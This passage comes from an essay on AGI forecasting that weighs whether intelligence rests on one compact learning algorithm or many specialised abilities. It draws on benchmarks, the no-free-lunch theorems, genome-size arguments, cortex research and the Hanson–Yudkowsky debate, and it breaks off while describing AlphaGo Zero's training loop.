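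The factor also can't reveal abilities that every model lacks, just as g can't reveal mechanisms that everyone has. An ability that every model lacks produces no differences between models, so it can't correlate with anything. A general factor could account for 90% of the variance on today's benchmarks while models still lacked any number of abilities that those benchmarks don't test. To find these gaps, someone has to start with a list of what general intelligence requires.

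### Lists of what is required

Hendrycks and his co-authors published a list of abilities in 2025 that comes from the same tradition as g. They turned the broad abilities in the modern form of Carroll's hierarchy into ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each domain is worth 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% matches a well-educated adult.

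GPT-4's 27% and GPT-5's 57% are averages over very uneven profiles. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. In a person with GPT-5's knowledge and mathematical ability, that zero would suggest brain damage, so we can't use the correlations between abilities in healthy people to predict which abilities will occur together in a machine. The scores are from 2025 and shouldn't be used to describe the models of late 2026.

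A list like this counts abilities, but one improvement to the learner could add several of them, so a 30-point increase between two models doesn't show whether their developers made one discovery or ten. Extrapolating the trend to 100% would also be risky, since a domain at zero may need something that the other nine didn't.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) gives a longer list of 23 constraints that Bakshi thinks any general intelligence must satisfy, and also claims that they are independent of one another. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, looked for constraints in AI research, anthropology, law and economics. He began with thirty candidates and merged those that seemed to follow from others or to work at the same level. Each constraint needed support from at least two of the four disciplines. One example is symbol grounding, the connection between a system's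 symbols and things in the world. It matters in AI research because a model's words might refer only to other words, and in law because someone whose words don't refer to a shared world can't be a witness.

Bakshi concludes that neither a single advance in architecture nor scaling alone can produce AGI. His argument relies on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held in 1974 that the concepts of sciences like economics don't reduce to those of physics. Money can be metal, paper or entries in a database, so no physical description fits all money and nothing else.

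But Fodor's thesis is about explanation, so it doesn't imply that each irreducible requirement needs its own invention. A child learns grammar, politeness and the rules of promising from the same conversations, even though they belong to different disciplines and none can be restated in terms of another. Bakshi also treats his list as provisional. He examines six of the constraints in depth, leaves seventeen as candidates for further study, and expects some to prove reducible or to yield to designs already in development. He offers five predictions that can test the framework, with conditions that would refute them. His current count of 23 requirements depends on one scheme of classification, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate of how many discoveries remain.

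### Pinker against the "wonder algorithm"

Pinker's case doesn't depend on any list. He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, and argues roughly as follows:

1. A strategy is only intelligent relative to a goal. A basketball tactic may be clever for winning a game and stupid for losing it on purpose.
2. It is also relative to an environment, because the same tactic may fail under different rules.
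3. Goals have to come from outside the system, and no physical system knows all the laws of the world it is in.
4. There are therefore as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and no "wonder algorithm", only better and better gadgets.

The first three steps are reasonable, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. A single procedure can take the goal and the observations as inputs and work out a different strategy for each case. Pinker also wrote that no logician had set out a normative model of general intelligence, but Legg and Hutter had published one fifteen years earlier, although nobody can compute it. Pinker needs evidence that no *practical* procedure covers a wide range of goals, and in 2022 he had some. He noted that nobody used GPT-3 to answer their email or to write an article or a legal brief, except as a demonstration. People now use general-purpose language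 models for all three.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on quantum computing, answered with a thought experiment. If the brain is a kind of computer, a machine could in principle simulate Einstein running a thousand times faster than the original. If similarly fast simulations of von Neumann and Jane Austen joined him, and they could all copy themselves, they would soon outthink everyone else. Pinker replied that Einstein was no genius in many areas, including quantum physics and world affairs, and that speed alone hardly helps in searching an exponentially large space of theories. Aaronson responded to the second point that the simulation would have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts as well as the extra speed.

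The thought experiment shows that something most people would call superintelligence is possible, but not whether there is a short route to it, because a copy of a brain would work equally well if the brain were made of a thousand separate mechanisms. Aaronson says he can't answer the engineering question.

In the second exchange, he compares Pinker to a 19th-century sceptic who hears about a device for sending letters, playing music, keeping accounts and simulating physics. The sceptic would be right that each of these was a formidable problem and that designers had a century of work ahead, but wrong to think that it made no sense to combine such different abilities in one machine. A computer handles all of them with one small set of basic operations, though people wrote the software for each separately. The dispute is over whether AI will still need separate work for each ability.

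### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in the field had the same dispute. LeCun said on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence. He thinks the phrase refers to human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is specialised. He calls people's sense that they are general an illusion. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't hold enough positions in memory to search far ahead. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an earlier talk in Paris in which he called AGI a misnomer because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized".

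Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. As The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he argued that a general architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks brains and large AI models both approximate such a system. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess. He found it remarkable that people, who evolved to hunt and gather, could invent chess at all, along with science and the 747.

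Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out his side at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny confusing "general" with "universal", because they think people are neither. They argue that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, it has finite memory, time and attention, and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. People don't notice the functions they can't represent because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

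Neither argument proves as much as it seems to. Hassabis's Turing-machine argument would also apply to a home computer from 1982, which could run any program if it had unlimited time and memory, but couldn't learn a language. A system's learning procedure has to be good, and even simple computers can run any such procedure in principle.

The "tiny fraction" argument has the opposite weakness, because it applies to every possible learner. Twenty yes-or-no facts can be combined in 2^20 ways, or about a million, so there are about 2^1,000,000 functions that assign a yes or no to each combination. Nearly all of these functions have no pattern and can only be written as a table with about a million entries. No person or machine can learn more than a tiny fraction of them from a modest number of examples, so the AGI that Hassabis wants to build would be specialised in the same sense that people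 are.

The two sides disagree less about what AI researchers should build. Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful things that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. Such a system would go beyond Legg's minimal AGI, and most people would surely call it general.

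A real disagreement about design remains. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the best results from a collection of specialised models and modules. Their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds laundry. LeCun has a separate reason for expecting a long wait. On the podcast, he called predictions of AGI within a year or two delusional because he thinks language models are the wrong way to learn about the real world, which would be a serious obstacle even if intelligence were perfectly general.

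### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Both sides appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, partly with William Macready. The version for search problems concerns an algorithm that looks for a good value of an unknown function f by trying one input after another. For any two algorithms a and b, and any list of values y₁ to yₘ that they might see at their first m different inputs,

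Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, a) = Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, b)

where both sums run over every possible function f from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of values. Averaged over all functions, then, every algorithm is exactly as likely as any other to come across good values.

The version for learning is easier to see in a small case. Suppose three yes-or-no facts determine a yes-or-no answer. There are eight combinations of facts, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. A learner has seen the right answers for seven combinations and must guess the eighth. Exactly two rules fit those seven answers, and they disagree about the eighth, so any guess is right under one and wrong under the other. Over all 256 rules, a learner that follows the evidence gets the eighth answer right 128 times, and so does one that always bets against the evidence.

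Goldfeder and colleagues argue from this result that no general-purpose algorithm is best for every problem, so any definition of AGI that covers every computable task requires something impossible. This is a fair objection to that definition. They also conclude that specialists win and that generality is intractable in practice, but the theorems don't support this, because they average over all functions with equal weight. Under that weighting, even after 10,000 sunrises, the sun is as likely not to rise tomorrow as it is to rise.

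The real world is very different from that average. A standard compression program can shrink a megabyte of English text to less than half its size. By the counting argument for description length, only about one in 2^4,000,000 possible megabyte files could shrink that much. The problems people care about come overwhelmingly from the rare functions with patterns in them, so a learner that looks for patterns loses nothing of value by doing badly on noise. Hassabis had already conceded the part of the theorem that matters when he said that finite systems specialise in their target. A system that specialised in the physical world and the things people do in it would be an AGI.

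The theorems don't support Hassabis either. They leave open whether the patterns in protein structures, contracts and kitchens are similar enough for one learner to find them all quickly, which only experiments can settle. Each field may instead have its own kind of regularity and need its own built-in assumptions.

Goldfeder and colleagues have a second argument that does not depend on the theorems. A system with a fixed amount of energy can use more of it on each task if it has fewer tasks, and if it divides the energy among infinitely many, each gets almost none. This argument is not decisive, because tasks have things in common. Someone who learns to read, for example, has learned part of what they need to study law, history and cookery. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks helps when the tasks share structure, but point out that it can hurt when they compete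 for the same parameters. They are probably right that a system built only to predict protein structures will do so better than a generalist of the same cost. But AGI forecasts are about a system that is good enough at everything, even if a specialist beats it at each task.

### Who makes the specialists

The essay on compactness suggests, with little confidence, that the pace of AI progress depends on whether intelligence is compact. If it is, better prediction in one field would carry over to others, and AI could advance very quickly. If intelligence is instead an ensemble, a system would have to learn each field separately, returns would fall off sharply, and strongly superhuman AI might never be worth the cost of building.

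However, the essay's ensemble hypothesis also covers a system that makes new narrow problem-solvers whenever it needs them. Such a system has many separate skills, but the part that makes the problem-solvers may be compact, and improving that part would improve all of them. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a small example. One algorithm learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and produced a separate network for each game. None of the three networks was general, but the algorithm didn't need people to supply strategy for any of the games.

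A forecaster who believes in many separate abilities still has to decide whether people will design each one or a learner will produce them from data, and how easily the learner could get that data. Researchers could test the compact hypothesis directly by training one model further in a single field, with its size fixed, and measuring how much it improves in the others. Comparisons between finished models can't isolate this effect, because developers change the size, data and training methods all at once.

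AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself in hours. In drug research or particle physics, as Pinker points out, data arrive only as fast as real-world processes allow, so making scientists a thousand times faster would not speed up the science by as much. A compact intelligence would face the same delay.

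## What the brain and the genome suggest

Some researchers think people develop much as AlphaZero did, starting with a compact design and learning nearly everything else. They point to how little information the genome can hold and how similar the regions of the cerebral cortex look. The cortex is the brain's folded outer sheet, and perception, language and planning mostly depend on it.

### The genome as an upper limit

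The argument from the genome has four steps:

1. A brain grows from a fertilised egg, whose DNA carries the inherited instructions for growing it.
2. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each can be any of four letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome comes to 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 million bytes.
3. Around half of the genome consists of repeated sequences, and much of the rest has no known function or serves other organs.
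4. The design of a newborn brain must therefore take up less than 775 megabytes, and probably far less.

Even the full 775 megabytes is smaller than the weights file of the little nanochat model.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has used this argument more than anyone, though his figures vary. His *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* puts the compressed genome at 30 to 100 million bytes, while his *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, on Edge, puts it at 23 million. In 2010 he started from 50 million bytes, assigned half to the brain, and converted that half into a million lines of code. Comparing mammals' genomes provides another check on the order of magnitude. Rands and colleagues did this in 2014 and estimated that natural selection preserves 8.2% of human DNA, which comes to about 64 megabytes for the whole body.

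An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and it takes about 36 bits to pick out one neuron among 86 billion. At that rate, a full list of connections would fill some 450 terabytes, nearly 600,000 times the size of the genome. The genome can therefore hold only rules for growing the connections, not a full list of them, and chance and experience have to determine the rest.

Kurzweil says he offered the estimate in reply to people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. The estimate is a good reply to them but much weaker evidence that intelligence comes down to one idea, because 25 megabytes is a large program, about 80 times the size of nanochat's code. If a specialised mental mechanism took 10 kilobytes to describe, 25 megabytes would have room for 2,500 of them.

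### What growth adds to the genome

The biologist PZ Myers thought the whole calculation was a mistake. He wrote in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the genome "is not the program; it's the data". For him the program is the growth of the organism, in which hundreds of billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. He gave the example of RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that is active in the brain. He was wrong that Kurzweil's method would shrink it to 12 bytes, because the compression mostly removes repeats and a sequence of 184 amino acids takes about 100 bytes. But his main point doesn't depend on that number. RHEB's function depends on its interactions with other proteins, and biologists had to discover those interactions by experiment because they couldn't read them off the sequence.

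The definition of description length has a place for this objection, because the machine that runs a genome is a living cell. To run the same program on a computer, one would have to add a description of the cell:

program for a newborn brain ≤ genome + contents of the egg + rules of chemistry

The rules of chemistry are short. The contents of the egg are harder to measure, but related species seem to share most of what matters in them. In 2003 researchers put the nucleus of an African wildcat's cell into a domestic cat's egg, a domestic cat carried the embryo, and the kitten was a wildcat. Such transfers usually fail between distantly related species, so the egg contributes something. The size of the genome is therefore an approximate limit on the complexity of the design, and nobody knows by how much the true complexity exceeds it.

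The computation is a much bigger problem. A program of this kind would have to simulate the chemistry of a growing embryo, which no computer can do. The inequality shows that a fairly short program exists, but one that skipped this simulation and ran at a useful speed might have to be much longer.

Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome. The NESS (2010), a sceptics' society, pointed out during the dispute that he and his critics agree on that much. Myers's second reply, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), compared the genome to a processor. He argued that the number of transistors in an Intel chip doesn't limit how complex the games and word processors that run on it can be, and that somebody still has to write those programs.

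This is true of an adult mind, but the genome argument concerns only the learner, not what it learns. A machine can get the extra information by training if it comes from experience, or use random numbers if it comes from chance, as LLMs do for their initial weights. Myers objects that every pyramidal neuron, a common cell type in the cortex, is unique, and that the differences matter. But identical twins have nearly the same genome and different wiring, and both can learn to talk and do arithmetic, so the details that differ between them can't be necessary for general intelligence.

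Myers also predicted, correctly, that by 2020 nobody would be able to feed an unknown protein sequence to a computer and get a complete description of its functions. But he had named protein folding as an unsolved first step, and at the end of 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the folded shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurements. It learned from known structures and didn't simulate the physics of folding, so researchers could predict the result of a biological process without reproducing the process.

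The neuroscientist Anthony Zador draws a different lesson from the small genome. In a 2019 paper he argued that animals owe most of their behaviour to inherited wiring, since many of them can walk, hide or hunt soon after birth. A genome too small to list the connections has to compress them into rules, which he calls the "genomic bottleneck". He later tested the idea on artificial networks with Koulakov and other colleagues. They trained a network, then had a much smaller "genomic" network generate its weights, compressing them by several orders of magnitude. On some tasks the generated networks performed nearly as well as the fully trained ones before any training of their own. On harder problems they also transferred better to new tasks.

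So a short genome can produce a lot of inborn skill. If Zador is right, people and animals learn quickly because evolution has already done much of the learning, and a machine with only a general learning rule would start far behind. It could catch up with more data and computation, or its designers could build in better starting assumptions.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized Kurzweil's forecasts in 2011. Kurzweil had predicted that the 21st century would bring 20,000 years' worth of progress at the current rate. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) presents that prediction alongside their answer, the "complexity brake". They argue that the more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it is "getting harder as we learn more".

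AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) summarizes Allen's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Researchers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building an equivalent from scratch, and Allen expected none of these by 2045. Brain science advances irregularly, and he saw no sign that it was speeding up exponentially. Duplicating a brain would require knowing how each part behaves, in addition to a good scan. Allen and Greaves compared relying on a scan alone to trying to simulate a bird's flight from only a complete diagram of its anatomy, an analogy that also appears in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. They thought AI research toward building an equivalent from scratch was progressing slowly, and that complexity was slowing it too.

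The neuroscientist Christof Koch made his own pessimistic calculation about reverse-engineering the brain. According to Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*, he joined the brain institute that Allen founded in spite of it, and modular structure offers a possible way round the problem. In an invented example, a thousand kinds of protein could form about 10^301 different groups, far too many to test. If they fell into 100 modules of ten, and only proteins in the same module interacted, there would be about 101,000 groups. The brake is therefore severe only if nearly everything in the brain affects everything else.

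Kurzweil answered Allen in the same magazine with the genome argument. If every circuit had its own design, he said, the brain's design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, more than the genome can hold. He accepted that experience adds information but pointed out that AI systems learn from experience too. He also stressed that the brain's structure is repetitive. In the passage Myers quotes, he described the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement, as one module of four types of neuron repeated about ten billion times.

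The dispute is over whether anyone has to understand the brain in detail to match it. Allen and Greaves allowed for building an equivalent from scratch, but they assumed this would mean working through comparable complexity. Kurzweil thought the basic principles would be enough.

Neuroscience since then has gone much as Allen and Greaves expected. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and they still can't simulate everything it does. But engineers who knew little more about the cortex than Allen did have built AI systems that write programs and pass professional exams. Allen was wrong about the pace of AI because he assumed it depended on the same kind of discovery as progress in brain science. This doesn't vindicate Kurzweil's method, because he expected the principles to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and LLMs came mostly from elsewhere. The brake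 could still apply to whatever LLMs lack, if researchers can only find what's missing by studying brains.

Neither side could measure how much progress was still needed. AI Impacts concluded that Allen's qualitative claims can't show whether progress will be too slow to reach a given point by a given date. Myers similarly complained that Kurzweil gave no baseline for how much neuroscientists already knew or needed to know.

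### One cortex or many modules

The neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle reported in 1957 that cells in a cat's cortex form vertical columns, and that the cells in each column respond to the same kind of touch. Two decades later he proposed that every part of the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex, performs the same basic operation. On this view, one area processes sight and another sound because they receive input from different nerves.

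In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), Jacob Cannell built a theory of the whole brain on this idea. He proposes that people learn all their significant mental algorithms and inherit only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits. He contrasts this with "evolved modularity", the theory that the mind is a collection of inborn programs, each for a problem that human ancestors faced.

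The best-known experiment supporting the uniform view comes from Mriganka Sur's laboratory. In newborn ferrets, the researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eye to the relay station that normally passes sound to the auditory cortex. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur reported in 2000 that the auditory cortex then developed cells tuned to lines at particular angles, as visual cortex does. A companion study tested whether the ferrets could see with the rewired cortex. The researchers had rewired only one side of the brain, and they used the normal side to train the ferrets to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. When a light appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets went to the spout for light.

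Cannell notes that the rewired cortex supported poorer vision than normal visual cortex does, perhaps because the surgery was crude. Inborn differences between the two areas might also explain the gap. The experiment exchanged one sense for another, so it doesn't show that the same tissue could have learned to plan or to speak. Cannell also points to blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in what would normally be visual cortex.

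Cannell himself raises the obvious objection that the same areas turn up in the same places in nearly everyone. Reading shows how this can happen without an inborn module. Literate adults have a patch of cortex that responds to written words, in much the same place whatever their script. Writing is only about 5,000 years old and most people's ancestors couldn't read, so evolution can't have built a reading module. Saygin and colleagues scanned children at five, before they could read, and again at eight, and found that the connections of the cortex at five predicted where the patch would later form. So an area's function can depend on what it connects to.

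The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed one version of the theory of modules in 1983. He argued that perception and language rely on modules that work fast, automatically and without access to the rest of what a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them. But Fodor did not think general reasoning was modular, and he doubted that science could explain it soon.

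Leda Cosmides and John Tooby extended the idea of modules to reasoning. Their main evidence came from a puzzle in which four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To check the rule, one must turn over E and 7, and fewer than a quarter of people get this right. Yet most people succeed when the same logical problem concerns a social rule, such as a minimum age for drinking beer. Cosmides and Tooby attributed the difference to an inborn mechanism for detecting cheats. Other psychologists think that people find it easier to reason about what is permitted, or that the wording makes the relevant cards stand out. A general learner could also show this pattern after years of experience with rules and people who break them.

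Research on faces supports both sides. Sugita (2008) raised monkeys for six months to two years without letting them see a face. When he showed them photographs, they preferred faces to other objects, which suggests an inborn bias. Arcaro and colleagues (2017) also kept monkeys from seeing faces as they grew up, and found that they never developed the patches of cortex that respond to faces in normal monkeys. Both results would make sense if monkeys are born with a preference that directs their attention to faces, and their cortex specialises in whatever they see often. Cannell's theory allows for this, since it includes a small library of inborn circuits.

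The skills that matter most to AGI forecasts, such as programming and science, are too recent to have evolved modules of their own. Pinker, who defends evolved modularity and rejects the "wonder algorithm", thinks people do such things by combining old faculties and extending them through metaphor, so that mathematics draws on an inborn sense of number, space and language. The evidence does not rule this out, but it counts against the stronger claim that each mature skill has its own inherited program.

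Cannell also took the early success of deep learning as proof that a simple architecture with a general learning method could lead to AGI. That claim was too strong in 2015, when networks were beating benchmarks in vision and speech. His examples of simple universal learners, Neural Turing Machines and Memory Networks, did not become the basis of later systems, but the general idea has held up better. The transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, appeared in 2017. It repeats one kind of layer many times, and training gives each copy its function.

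### Byrnes's simple(ish) core

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes turns the uniform cortex and the small genome into an argument about how people will build AGI. There is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", argues Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, and LLMs don't have it. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The human cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random settings and repeats about 100 million similar units.
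2. Anyone who doubts this still has to accept that the whole brain's algorithm fits in a small genome.
3. Human ancestors had little time to evolve after they separated from those of chimpanzees.
4. The resulting design, without modification, went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with survival on the savannah.
5. A fairly simple learning algorithm can therefore produce general intelligence, and researchers have yet to discover it.

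Byrnes supports the last step by noting that neuroscientists have dozens of incompatible theories of what the layers of the cortex do. If one of these theories were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a program that sees, talks and founds companies, but the existing simulations are far too limited to do that.

Byrnes also uses the cortex to question how much separate work each new skill needs. Eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and a person who wants to pilot a new kind of remote-controlled robot works out how within hours. He expects the same of AGI, whereas the usual view is that somebody, human or AI, will have to develop AI for industrial design, then for robotics, and so on. He thinks LLM developers are making up for the missing algorithm with vast amounts of computation and piecemeal engineering.

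One objection is that, with billions of dollars at stake, somebody would already have found such an algorithm if it existed. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in profitable fields, but he offers counterexamples, including wheels on suitcases and Judea Pearl's simple framework for reasoning about causes, which ended decades of confusion. These examples show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time. They give no reason to think that people are overlooking one in this case, and for that claim Byrnes relies on the cortex.

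Allen and Greaves thought the growing detail of neuroscience would slow progress. Byrnes expects it to speed progress later, because 100,000 papers on the workings of the brain will become easy to use once someone understands the outline. He is guessing about how scientists will use those papers. He does not expect anyone to understand the outline soon, and thinks the next paradigm is probably 5 to 25 years away.

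### The short distance from chimpanzees

Human and chimpanzee ancestors separated about six or seven million years ago. The two genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, and roughly half of these changed on the human side. Most of these human changes have no effect. If 8.2% of them matter, the same share that selection preserves across the genome, that leaves about 1.4 million, and recording the position and new letter of each would take about 6 megabytes. This is probably an overestimate, because the parts of the genome that matter change more slowly than the rest.

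The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane estimated in 1957 that selection can establish about one new variant every 300 generations. At 25 years a generation, that allows only about a thousand variants in seven million years, or 4 kilobytes. Many geneticists consider his limit too strict. The inherited difference between a chimpanzee's mind and a person's is therefore between the size of a page or two of code and that of a large program, which is still small compared with the whole genome.

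But these figures measure only the last step in the evolution of human intelligence. Chimpanzees already have a cortex, memory, curiosity and a social life, which evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce. The small difference between chimpanzees and humans doesn't show that intelligence is simple, just as turning a good software product into an excellent one by changing a few thousand lines doesn't show that the product is simple.

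The last step may also have been mostly a matter of size. The human brain weighs about three times as much as a chimpanzee's, and Herculano-Houzel reported in 2009 that it has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Small genetic changes can enlarge a cortex. In 2020 researchers put ARHGAP11B, a gene that only humans have, into marmoset embryos, and the fetuses grew a larger and more folded cortex. If people are chimpanzees with more neurons and a few adjustments, the comparison supports scaling at least as well as it supports the need for an undiscovered algorithm. The case for scaling LLMs would then depend partly on whether they already have the equivalent of what chimpanzees have.

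### Brains and culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people dominate the planet because they accumulate knowledge over generations, and that individuals are less clever than this dominance suggests. People with roughly modern brains have existed for perhaps 300,000 years and have farmed for about 12,000, so the brain design that Byrnes admires produced no agriculture for some 96% of that time. European explorers with modern brains and good equipment starved in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers didn't know how to find and prepare the food there.

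In 2007 Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On physical problems, which involved space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees each scored about 68%. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children scored about 74% and the apes about 35%. Older children would have done far better on the physical problems too, but they would also have had years of teaching.

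This weakens the fourth step of Byrnes's argument. No single brain invented the rocket, and an isolated copy of the brain's algorithm would not do so either. It weakens his conclusion less, because culture needs brains that can acquire and extend it. Chimpanzees that psychologists raised and taught in human homes did not learn to talk or pass on a growing body of knowledge. Byrnes also points to Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without exposure to a grammatical language. That is hard to explain if the brain only absorbs what others already know.

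The cultural account changes what the core might be, because the human advantage could lie in learning from other people more than in solving problems alone. A machine with that ability would have access to most of recorded culture from the start, and LLMs train on this material. Byrnes thinks LLMs are limited because they get nearly all their power from imitating human text. In his view, imitation takes them quickly to the level of existing knowledge but gives them no clear way past it.

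### How much of the cortex language models may already match

Some of Byrnes's critics reply that LLMs already do most of what the cortex does, since both build a model of the world by predicting what comes next. Several quite different network designs perform about as well as the transformer, so the exact algorithm may matter less than the amount of data and computation. These critics expect AGI to be an LLM with additions that resemble other parts of the brain, such as the hippocampus, which helps form lasting memories, or the deeper structures that handle reward and motivation.

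Brain recordings offer less direct support than they first seemed to. Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) used the internal activity of language models to predict people's brain responses to sentences. On some sets of recordings, the best models predicted nearly all the variation that any model could explain, given the noise in the data. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues re-examined such results in 2024 and found that much of the match came from simple features, such as sentence length and a word's position in the sentence. With one common way of dividing the data, a measure of the time between recordings predicted brain responses better than the language models did. Two systems can also learn in completely different ways and still represent a sentence similarly.

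The amount of data that children and language models need is better evidence about the learning algorithm. A child hears at most about 100 million words by the age of twelve, while Meta trained Llama 3, a leading model of 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which is more than 100,000 times as much text. Byrnes's missing algorithm could explain the gap, but so could Zador's inherited wiring or what children learn by seeing and touching things.

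Byrnes says in his essay that he won't argue for the claim that LLMs will never reach AGI. His example is that no AI could write a business plan and grow a company to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Very few people can do that either, and an AI's failure wouldn't show whether the algorithm, the memory or the training was at fault.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* accepts, for the sake of argument, that intelligence has a simple core, but disputes what Byrnes infers from it. LLMs arguably have a simple core too, since a 30-page guide could convey much of how they work, yet they took many years of research to reach their present level. The commenter adds that the brain looks far more complex than an LLM. An early brain-like algorithm would probably also be inefficient, so developers might first make it useful by running it with a lot of computation or combining it with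 LLMs. In that case, more engineering would follow the discovery of the core, and we can't infer from the genome how long that would take.

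## One key insight or many small ones

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Much of the argument was about how much engineering has to follow a good idea. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into the design of a mind would supply most of its power, while Hanson thought the power would come from a large stock of knowledge and many modest tools. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011.

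### What each side expected

Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of 2008 from superhuman AI, and thought only one or two of them might be really important. His main evidence was the gap between people and chimpanzees, which he attributed mostly to better algorithms rather than bigger brains. He therefore didn't think hardware was the obstacle. He estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a person's, so a small team with the right ideas might build superhuman AI alone.

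Hanson's test case from the history of technology was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if a few key insights were enough, the team should have pulled far ahead of everyone else. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never fed back strongly enough into the process of improvement, whereas an AI redesigning itself would.

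Hanson gave further reasons in his 2011 post *Debating Yudkowsky*. According to research on innovation, most of the value comes from many small improvements, and the rare broad improvements usually depend on many small ones. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so he saw no reason for it to be an exception. Older AI researchers told him that new architectures were mostly rearrangements of old ones. He added that AI's successes tended to come when cheaper hardware let people run old methods with more computing power.

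He also answered Yudkowsky's evidence from humans. He argued that scores on mental tests can correlate even if clever brains have no special feature, for reasons like those behind Thomson's bonds and mutualism. He credited human dominance over chimpanzees to culture, as Henrich does.

Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed that big insights exist, though Hanson expected only a few, along with many small ones. They disagreed about how much of the remaining progress toward AGI would come from the big ones, and so about what AI research would look like. Yudkowsky's view implied sudden jumps, modest hardware and little need for human knowledge. Hanson's view implied expensive systems full of knowledge, with many contributors and increasingly standard designs.

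### Cyc and the value of knowledge

Hanson thought one existing project, Cyc, was promising. Since 1984, Douglas Lenat and his colleagues had been entering common-sense facts by hand into this database, which uses formal logic to reason about them. For example, Cyc stores the fact that Bob works as an engineer as a link labelled "works as" between a symbol for Bob and a symbol for engineers. Lenat had earlier written Eurisko, a program that invented its own rules of thumb, and concluded from it that AI programs learned slowly because they contained so little knowledge.

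Yudkowsky expected Cyc to fail and proposed a test that would replace every English name in the system with a random string, then check what it could still do. IBM's Deep Blue would play chess just as well, because its skill doesn't depend on what the pieces are called. Cyc would be left with some logic and arithmetic, and nothing in it would connect the strings to the world.

Cyc still has customers, but no leading AI system is built on it. Hanson conceded in 2011 that Cyc didn't learn fast, and suggested it might have too little content or the wrong kind. Language models start in the condition Yudkowsky's test would produce. Each token is an arbitrary number to an untrained network, and the network has to learn from examples how that number relates to the others.

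The failure of Cyc is evidence against entering knowledge by hand. It is weaker evidence against Hanson's broader claim that a capable system needs a great deal of knowledge, since LLMs contain far more knowledge than Cyc and are far more capable.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. Earlier versions had begun by imitating expert players and used separate networks to suggest moves and to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used one network for both. It started with random settings and the rules of the game, then repeated a cycle:

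1. The network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search procedure uses these guesses to explore promising lines of play, and usually arrives at better move probabilities than the network's own.
3. The program picks a move from the improved probabilities and plays the game out against itself.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its guesses move closer to the search results and to the actual winner.

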